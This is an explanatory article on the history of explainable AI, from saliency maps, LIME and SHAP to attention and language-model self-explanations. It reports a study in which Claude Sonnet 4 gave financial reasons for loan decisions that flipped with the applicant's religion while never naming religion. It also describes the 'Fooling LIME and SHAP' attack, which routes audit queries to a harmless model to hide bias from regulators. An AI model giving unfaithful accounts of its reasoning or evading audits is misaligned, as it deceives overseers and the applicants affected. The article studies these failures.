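# How the explainability debate changed when models began to explain themselves in words

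## What does it mean to explain a model's output?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. It got its name and its own funding in the mid-2010s. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and even the people who built it often cannot tell why it produced a particular output. This matters much more when the output is a diagnosis or a refused loan than when the model is sorting holiday photographs.

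Most of the difficulty comes from neural networks. A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, sums the results and passes new numbers on. A training procedure, rather than a developer, sets the weights by adjusting them slightly over many examples until the outputs improve. The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are called activations. An engineer can print them all, but there may be millions, and none has a label such as "income" or "risk".

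A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes an answer by adding one token to the end of the text and then repeating the computation.

### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank feeds loan applications to a language model as text and asks it to approve or reject each one. One applicant earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,720 of it towards existing debts, a debt-to-income ratio of 43%. She made two late payments in the past year. The model rejects her application, and she asks the bank why. The bank could give her at least four different kinds of answer.

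The bank could give the applicant a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Say the model assigns "approve" a probability of 70% for a typical applicant and 25% for her. The attribution divides the 45-point gap among the entries on her form: minus 32 for the debt ratio, minus 15 for the late payments, minus 4 for a short credit history, and plus 6 for a steady job. SHAP, a method from 2017, produces scores that add up to the gap in this way. If the bank colours the words of the application by score, the result is a saliency map.

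The bank could instead fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one and is read in its place. An analyst changes the application in a few thousand small ways, records the model's decision each time, and looks for a short rule that reproduces those decisions. The rule might be to reject applicants whose debts take more than 40% of their income and who have more than one recent late payment. LIME, from 2016, builds a simple model of this kind around a single case.

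The other two explanations are available only because the model can write. The bank could have asked for a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The model might have written that debts already take 43% of income, that this is high for a new loan, and that the late payments add to the risk, before answering "reject". Since the model predicts each word from all the words before it, this text can change the decision.

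Finally, the applicant could ask the model a week later why she was refused and get the reply, "Your existing debts are high relative to your income." By then the refusal is part of the model's input. The model generates a likely continuation of that input, and the computation that produces the reply need not resemble the one that produced the refusal. Both this reply and the chain of thought are self-explanations, accounts in words that a model gives of its own output.

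All four explanations are local, meaning that they concern one decision. A global explanation would describe how the model treats applications in general. Lipton (2016) cautioned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a saliency map may look very different after a single pixel of the image changes. Similarly, an explanation of a refusal at 43% may tell the applicant little about her chances at 35%.

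Lipton also distinguished transparency, where a person can follow how the model works, from post-hoc explanations, which people extract from a model they cannot follow. The attribution, the surrogate rule and the later reply are all post hoc. A chain of thought does not fit either category well. It comes before the answer and may help produce it, but it is still an output of the network and does not describe the computation that produced its words.

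The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, and credit scoring has long had one. Lipton reported that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, used logistic regression, which multiplies each of a modest number of inputs by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. FICO gave interpretability as a reason for the choice. Given the weights, the applicant could redo the sum and see which input led to her rejection. But a weighted sum over thousands of inputs is no easier to understand than a small neural network, and the weights can mislead. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age as an input.

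Researchers have never agreed on how to use the words "interpretability" and "explainability". Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, describe a traditional usage in which "interpretability" applies to models that people can follow unaided and "explainability" to models that need a second method to supply the reasons. Stumpf, in *Transparency and Explainable AI (XAI)*, a lecture for computer-science students, uses "explainability" for a system's ability to explain itself and "interpretability" for a user's ability to form a mental model of it. Many researchers use the two words interchangeably.

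### Faithfulness and plausibility

The applicant now has four explanations, which more or less agree that her debts were the problem but may still be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a person, with its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the output.

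An explanation can sound convincing without reflecting how a model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on reasons written by people. It learns what a good reason sounds like, but nothing in its training ties its explanations to the decisions they accompany. Language models raise a similar worry because they learn to imitate how humans explain human decisions, as *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) observed.

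Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that the worst kind of explanation may be one that is convincing but false. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation beside it and takes that for the model's real reasoning. An obviously bad explanation would at least put the judge on guard, but a convincing one could mislead the judge in a decision with legal consequences.

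Researchers have since found a language model doing something similar with loans. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications and write out their reasoning before each decision. They then made paired versions that differed in one attribute. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rejected one version and approved the other. Its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. The model did not give religion as a reason in either case.

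Either text, read alone, could pass for the work of a careful loan officer. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a single flipped decision could be chance. The count over all the applications is better evidence. The model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap that chance would almost never produce. Where the decision flipped, religion appeared as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses, even counting remarks that it was "not a factor". Still, the effect is small. For most applicants the extra sentence did not change the decision, and the financial reasons in the text may well have been the ones that mattered.

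When no such pair is available, researchers check faithfulness by testing for what should follow if the explanation were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that asking people whether the explanation looks right doesn't work, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They identified three assumptions behind the tests that researchers use instead.

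- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A surrogate rule that disagrees with the bank's model on some applications is then not a faithful account of it.
- A model decides similar cases alike if and only if its reasoning about them is alike. If two nearly identical applicants get refusals with quite different explanations, the method that produced the explanations is suspect.
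- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. This licenses a test by erasure: delete the entry with the biggest score, here the debt ratio, and see whether the decision changes.

None of these holds strictly. Two models could refuse exactly the same people, one because of their debts and the other because of something correlated with debt. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that faithfulness should not be judged as pass or fail. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did, and a determined critic will find such an input. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models and tasks or kinds of input.

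### Predicting what the model will do next

Another way to judge an explanation is by its simulatability, which is how well a reader of the explanation can predict what the model will do on other inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with people in two ways. In forward simulation, people study examples with explanations and then predict the model's output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output after a change to that input. For the applicant, this would mean predicting whether the model will approve them if they pay off enough debt to get down to 35%.

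Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped 32 trained students predict the outputs of two models. One model classified film reviews, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Few of the five explanation methods clearly improved the students' predictions, and the students' ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones would help.

Chen and colleagues applied the counterfactual test to self-explanations. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues define precision as the share of such expectations that come true. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models of the time, precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get half right. More plausible explanations were not more precise, and whether the model gave its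 reasons before or after the answer made little difference.

Researchers disagree about whether such a test measures faithfulness. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, in which a human has to make the predictions. They point out that a printout of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to anyone trying to predict the network's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and scores an explanation's faithfulness by how much it improves a second model's predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) treats simulatability as a measure of usefulness to the reader and leaves internal faithfulness aside.

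On either view, a wrong prediction counts against the explanation. The disagreement is over what a correct prediction proves, since an explanation can predict a model's output without identifying what the model responds to. The rule "reject anyone with debts above 40% of income" might forecast the bank's model very well even if the model responds to the applicant's postcode, provided that people with heavy debts live in the same few places and nobody tests a case that breaks the pattern.

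Older papers use "simulatable" differently. Lipton called a model simulatable if a person could work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the word in that sense when it limits the depth of decision trees to keep them readable.

### When the program could read out its rules

Computers answered "why?" in words decades before language models did. In the 1970s, a Stanford group built MYCIN to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that runs if-then rules supplied by human specialists. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind the question in English. Typing HOW showed the rules, or the doctor's own earlier answers, that had established a fact. Scott, Clancey and colleagues explain in *Methods for Generating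 Explanations* that the program recorded each goal it pursued and each rule it tried, then filled in English templates from the rules and that record. Its answers were therefore almost guaranteed to be faithful to its reasoning. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the feature grew out of a debugging command, and a later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were their most important requirement for such a system.

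*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes a limit Clancey ran into when trying to teach medical students from the same rules. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and blackens permanent teeth. MYCIN could print the rule but not the reason, which nobody had put into the program. An expert system for loans could likewise have printed its 40% rule without explaining why the line was at 40, and a neural network has no such rule to print.

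### A short outline, 2013 to 2026

- 2013: Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman published saliency maps for networks that classify images.
- 2016: Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME, and Lipton warned that post-hoc explanations could be plausible and misleading.
- 2017: Lundberg and Lee published SHAP.
- 2018: Adebayo and colleagues published "sanity checks" that cast doubt on several kinds of saliency map.
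- 2019: Researchers argued over whether attention weights, which set how heavily a network draws on each word of a text, explain its output.
- 2020: Jacovi and Goldberg separated faithfulness from plausibility, and Hase and Bansal tested explanations on people.
- 2022: Wei and colleagues published chain-of-thought prompting, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the year.
- 2023: Turpin and colleagues, and separately Lanham and colleagues, questioned whether chains of thought were faithful.
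- 2025: Emmons and colleagues argued that on hard enough tasks a model needs its chain of thought, which makes the text worth monitoring.
- 2026: Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for influences that a model's reasoning leaves out. In the same month, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reported that self-explanations helped to predict the behaviour of every model tested.

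## How did saliency maps and surrogate models explain a prediction?

In the 2010s, researchers explained neural networks by studying how the output depends on the input. They changed the input, or calculated the effect of a small change, and used the results to score pixels, words or entries on a form. A score is meaningful only relative to an altered input, such as the same photograph with one pixel slightly darker or the same loan application with the income missing. The main methods use different comparisons, so they can give different scores for the same prediction even when the scores are calculated correctly.

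### Gradient saliency

The simplest comparison is with an almost identical input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with linear models. In a linear image classifier, the score for a class such as "dog" is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but very close to any one image a linear function approximates it well. The weights of that function are the gradient, a list of slopes that gives how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes:

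$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here *S*<sub>c</sub> is the score for class *c*, *I* stands for the pixel values, and *I*<sub>0</sub> is the image being explained. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes layer by layer during training, gives the slope of the score with respect to every pixel in one backward pass through the network.

To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign of each slope. For colour images, they kept the largest of each pixel's red, green and blue values. A bright spot therefore marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot, but the map does not show in which direction. The user makes few choices beyond which class to examine and how to combine the colours.

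The 2013 paper claimed fairly little for these maps as explanations. It mainly claimed that steep slopes should fall on the object, which Simonyan and colleagues tested by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public contest. With five guesses per image, their error rate was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but that system had trained for the task, while theirs had learned only from labels naming what each picture showed. The result is good evidence that the maps tend to land on the object, but weaker evidence that the network relied on the pixels they highlight.

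In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, from the same year, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made a larger change to the image. They covered one patch at a time and recorded how the classifier's output changed. This requires a separate run of the network for every patch, but it measures the effect of losing that patch entirely.

### Integrated Gradients

A feature can matter a great deal to a prediction and still have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function with one input, whose output equals the input until the input reaches 1 and then stays at 1. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat at 2, so the gradient gives the input a score of 0. Similarly, a loan applicant with a very high income could get a score of zero for income, because earning slightly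 less would not affect the approval.

Their solution, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline, which is an input that stands for the absence of information. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the slopes on the way. The score for feature *i* is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where *F* is the network's output, *x* is the input, *x*′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is how far the feature has moved. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the journey and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, the input has moved by 2, and the score is 1.

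That score accounts for the whole rise in the output. With many features, the scores always sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in output. A computer can only check a limited number of points on the line, but 20 to 300 were usually enough to come within 5%. Users can compare the sum of the scores with the change in output and add more points if the two don't match.

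The baseline is harder to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image for pictures, and for text they replaced the list of numbers that represents each word with zeros. No real sentence is represented that way, but they argued that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers. The choice of baseline affects the scores in ways that are easy to miss. For example, if the baseline is black, any black pixel gets a score of exactly zero because its value is the same as the baseline's.

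Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on testing the method by experiment and defended it with axioms, properties that they thought every attribution should have. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels makes the output drop sharply, the scores may be right, or the network may not have been trained on images with missing pixels. One axiom requires that two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical scores, even if they are built differently. Another requires a score of zero for any feature that the output does not depend on. They also argued that the straight line was the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave new sets of axioms that only this method satisfies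 within a class of attributions.

The researchers claimed that the scores help engineers find faults. In a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the scores showed that the network treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours got identical scores, which led the researchers to a flaw in how the network combined its inputs. They also said that the method did not show how features interacted or what logic the network used.

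### LIME

Integrated Gradients requires access to the network's slopes, which a bank that rents its model from another company may not have. Some models, such as collections of decision trees, have no usable slopes at all. LIME only requires the ability to run the model on new inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that goes roughly as follows:

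1. Break the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts removed. In an image, a removed patch turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a handful of the parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

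Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the original model and *G* is the family of simple models allowed. The first term measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near the input *x*, and the second penalises complexity. For linear explanations, the first term is a weighted squared error:

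$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Each *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts it kept, and *D* is its distance from the original. The width σ determines what counts as nearby. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and a copy twice as far away gets 0.02.

The result is the short weighted sum that best imitates the model around one input. It depends on how the user divides the input into parts, measures distance, sets σ and limits the number of parts. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the method would miss some behaviour whatever the user chose. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no patch of the photograph can explain why. If the model is strongly non-linear even among close neighbours of the input, no weighted sum will imitate it faithfully.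 They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the user that number.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, made much bolder claims than the work on gradient maps. It claimed that LIME could explain any classifier faithfully, and that people with no training in machine learning could use it to decide which models to trust. To check faithfulness, the researchers built classifiers simple enough that they knew which features, ten at most, went into each prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of these features on average. The test is strong because the right answer is known, but this also limits it to models that people could already read.

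One example in the LIME paper was a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On religious and atheist websites, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%.

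LIME's developers also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and twelve mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterward, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may come from looking at the pictures twice, but probably not most of it.

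### SHAP

LIME's inventors chose its weights because they seemed reasonable. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted to derive the scores from principles, so they used a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In their method, SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the proceeds.

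Suppose a bank's model outputs the probability of approving a loan and uses only two features, income and postcode. With neither feature known, the output for an applicant is 0.30. It is 0.50 with income alone, 0.40 with postcode alone, and 0.80 with both. The amount each feature adds depends on which is added first, so the Shapley value averages that amount over both orders.

| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
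|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Postcode first | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Income scores 0.30 and postcode 0.20, which add up to the rise of 0.50. Alone, income would add only 0.20 and postcode 0.10. The other 0.20 appears only when the model has both, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between them. The final scores alone don't show that part of the credit came from the combination.

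For any number of features, the score of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a set that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the model knows only the features in *S*. The bracket is what feature *i* adds to that set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, it is always one half.

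The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) includes an example from a real credit-default model. The model's output for one borrower was 1.00, compared with an average of 0.53, and the outstanding loan balance accounted for 0.36 of the 0.47 difference.

Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores. They then proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this kind with three properties. The scores plus a starting value must equal the model's output. A feature missing from the input must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, that feature's score must not fall.

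The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 20. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with different weights. In LIME, a copy gets less weight the more it differs from the original. Kernel SHAP also gives a large weight to copies with almost everything removed, since they show what a feature does nearly on its own. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine of them gets a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five gets about 0.0014.

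Lundberg and Lee also claimed that SHAP matches human intuition better than other methods do. In one test, they described a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, but only 2 for a patient with both, and asked people to divide the 2 between the symptoms. SHAP gives each symptom 1. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the other methods. The test assumes that a good explanation is the one a person who understands the model would give. That is reasonable for a rule about coughs and fevers, but nobody understands a large network well enough to give such an explanation.

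### How to leave a feature out

The loan example took for granted that the model could run without a postcode. Most models need a complete input, so something has to fill the gap, and there are at least three candidates:

- **A fixed value.** The analyst picks one reference postcode and uses it whenever the real one is missing.
- **Values from the whole population.** The analyst tries the postcodes of many other applicants and averages the outputs.
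- **Values that fit the rest of the form.** The analyst averages only over applicants who share the features already known, such as people with the same income.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) pointed out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that each option leads to a different Shapley value, so a proof that the formula is unique does not make the scores unique. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the third option but often used the second to calculate it, assuming that features are independent of each other, which is rarely true in real data.

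The difference matters most to someone checking a model for discrimination. Suppose the bank's model ignores postcodes, but rich and poor applicants live in different places. The third option still gives the postcode a score, because learning it changes the expected income and so the expected output. The first two options give it zero. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The third option gave scores to the seven unused features, and a fixed baseline gave them none. Both results are correct, because the third option measures what a feature reveals and a fixed baseline measures what the model uses.

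Other methods besides SHAP also involve choosing a substitute. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) described 26 methods, including LIME, as ways of simulating the removal of features. They differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they explain, and how they condense the results into a score.

Two attribution methods can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two amounts, one supported by an applicant's income and the other by their collateral. The baseline for both amounts is 0, and this applicant's income supports 1 while their collateral supports 3. Integrated Gradients gives income all the credit, because the income amount is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant's values. The Shapley value gives each feature half, because neither amount increases the loan while the other stays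 at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues discussed this function in 2017 and thought that preferring one answer was "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) goes further and argues that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. It recommends that researchers report the baseline, the substitute values and similar choices alongside every heat map.

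### Attention weights

Researchers had to build the methods above and apply them to a finished model. Attention weights were already there, because the network computes them in the course of producing its output. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced them to help a network translate long sentences. Earlier translation networks squeezed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. The new network kept a separate list for every source word and, for each word it wrote, took a weighted average of them. A small component gives source word *j* a relevance score *e*<sub>ij</sub> for output word *i*, and the network converts the scores into weights:

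$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

If three source words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are always positive and sum to 1, so they look like shares of the credit for the output.

Attention weights also looked sensible. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted them as a grid, with the English words on one side and the French on the other, and read it as showing which source words were more important for each word of the translation. When the network wrote "zone", the weight fell on "Area", then moved backwards through "Economic" and "European", as French word order requires. For "l'" in "l'homme", the network put weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because a translator needs the noun to choose the right article.

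Others soon presented attention as a form of explanation. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) used attention to visualise what a captioning network "sees" as it writes each word. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built a model for health records whose attention weights pointed to particular past visits and diagnoses. They trained and tested it on the records of 263,000 patients and claimed it was about as easy to interpret as traditional models such as logistic regression.

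An attention weight measures only the share of one list of numbers in one average, and by then that list no longer stands for a single word. Even in the 2014 network, the list for each source word carried information about the whole sentence. Later calculations may also amplify the average's effect or remove it.

The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, added another difficulty. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made attention the network's only way of moving information between words. For every word, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares one word's query with every word's key to get the weights, and uses them to average the values:

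$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In the previous formula, softmax converts scores to weights, and *d*<sub>k</sub> is the length of each key. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit that such models might be more interpretable, and they printed examples of weights that seemed to follow grammar. But the network runs eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel at each of 18 points, so a single translation produces 144 grids of weights. Anyone who wants to show one heat map has to pick a grid or decide how to combine them.

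In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues warned that an input word can influence the output by routes other than attention. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, listed a series of papers that claimed attention made models interpretable. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested whether the words with high attention weights were responsible for the output. In *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), the use of attention as explanation is still an open research question.

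## What went wrong with saliency maps and surrogate models?

By 2018, engineers could choose among many ways of scoring pixels, words and form entries, and most of the published examples looked sensible. A heat map for a photograph of a bird would highlight the bird, but few people had checked whether the map depended on how the network recognised it. Over the next few years, researchers tested this and related assumptions, and several popular methods did badly. Some of the tests also turned out to be flawed.

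### Randomising the network

A network's weights hold everything it has learned. Replacing them with random numbers leaves the network unable to recognise anything, so an explanation of its output should then look very different. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output, and after each step measured how closely the new saliency maps resembled the originals.

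Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels in a training set and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95% of those labels. Such a network has memorised its examples and does no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map can't reflect any real link between images and labels. In their medical example, if a map stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it doesn't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

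Plain gradient maps changed a lot in both tests, and so did GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its pictures look cleaner, but they barely changed when the researchers randomised the weights.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird was still visible after several steps, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. With a black baseline, the formula multiplies the slopes for each pixel by its brightness, so the photograph remains visible even when the slopes are noise.

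Adebayo and colleagues then compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation, looked strikingly similar to that output. To see why, they worked out the gradient for a tiny network with a single random 3-by-3-pixel filter. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout an even patch of sky but changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even though the network has learned nothing.

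Two later papers questioned the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the choice of images could explain some of the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing else, so an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit. A correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit too, so the two maps can match without any fault in the method. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks where the correct maps would differ. In one, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, so it passed the test.

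Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a map of pure noise scores excellently on these checks, because two random maps never resemble each other. This favours plain gradients, which are noisy anyway. They also pointed out that randomising from the output end leaves the early layers intact for much of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, later layers cannot either, so an accurate map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. When they instead blurred regions of the image and compared the effect on the output with the maps' scores for those regions, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

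These replies undermine the ranking of methods more than the idea behind the test. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that nobody should debug a network with a map that doesn't depend on the network. But a method can fail the test for reasons other than a flaw in the method, and passing proves little if noise can pass. The claim that holds up best is that people can't tell by looking at a map whether it depends on the network. Researchers still run the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports it for the new kind of map it introduces.

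### Hiding discrimination from LIME and SHAP

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) examines deliberate deception, which was not the aim of Guided Backpropagation's inventors. In its scenario, a company wants to use a model that discriminates in loan or bail decisions. A regulator can run the model on any input and will use LIME or SHAP to look for bias.

The altered copies that both methods rely on often look nothing like real people. For example, LIME might add random noise to every entry on a loan form and produce an applicant whose age, income and job make no sense together. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell real cases from altered ones, and put it in front of two models:

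$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The discriminating model *f* makes the decisions about real applicants. Most of the queries that LIME and SHAP send are altered copies of applicants' data, so the answers they get come mostly from ψ, a harmless model.

The researchers made *f* as biased as possible. It used only race on two datasets, one about defendants in Florida and one about crime in American communities, and only gender on a German dataset of loan applicants. The harmless model used an invented feature unrelated to race on the first two datasets, and the size of the repayments relative to income on the German one. The table shows how often the attack removed race or gender from first place in the explanation.

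| Dataset | Cases in the dataset | Removed from first place in LIME | Removed from first place in SHAP | SHAP attack: decisions that matched *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 1,000 applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In one case from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterward. The coefficient for an invented feature rose from 0 to 0.42.

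In the attack on LIME, the combined model made exactly the same decisions on real cases as the biased model *f*. The attack worked less well against SHAP. The detector misclassified some real cases as altered, so between 9% and 25% of decisions no longer matched those of *f*. When the harmless model used two features rather than one, the attack removed race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities. Slack and colleagues think that SHAP's adding-up rule spreads the credit over several features when none stands out.

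The attack shows that an unbiased-looking explanation is not evidence of an unbiased model, but a regulator would still have ways to catch one that is biased. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so running both would have caught them. The regulator could also count the real decisions by race, which would immediately expose a model this crude, though a subtler bias would be harder to find. Filling in missing entries with values that fit the rest of the form should make the altered copies harder for the model to detect, but as the diabetes example showed, this can give scores to features the model never uses. Researchers have continued to work on defences, including one in *SHLIME* (2025).

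Gradient maps have a similar weakness. Slack and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and others, who could make a saliency map show almost anything they chose by changing the image in ways people could not see.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seemed to avoid some of these problems, because the network uses them to compute its output. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, such as gradients or the effect of deleting the word. They also expected that shifting the weights to different words would change the prediction.

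The researchers trained recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Across these tasks, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from roughly zero to just under 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average was higher, between 0.5 and 0.8, in simpler networks that processed each word without its context. This fits the earlier worry that the numbers stored for a word also carry its context.

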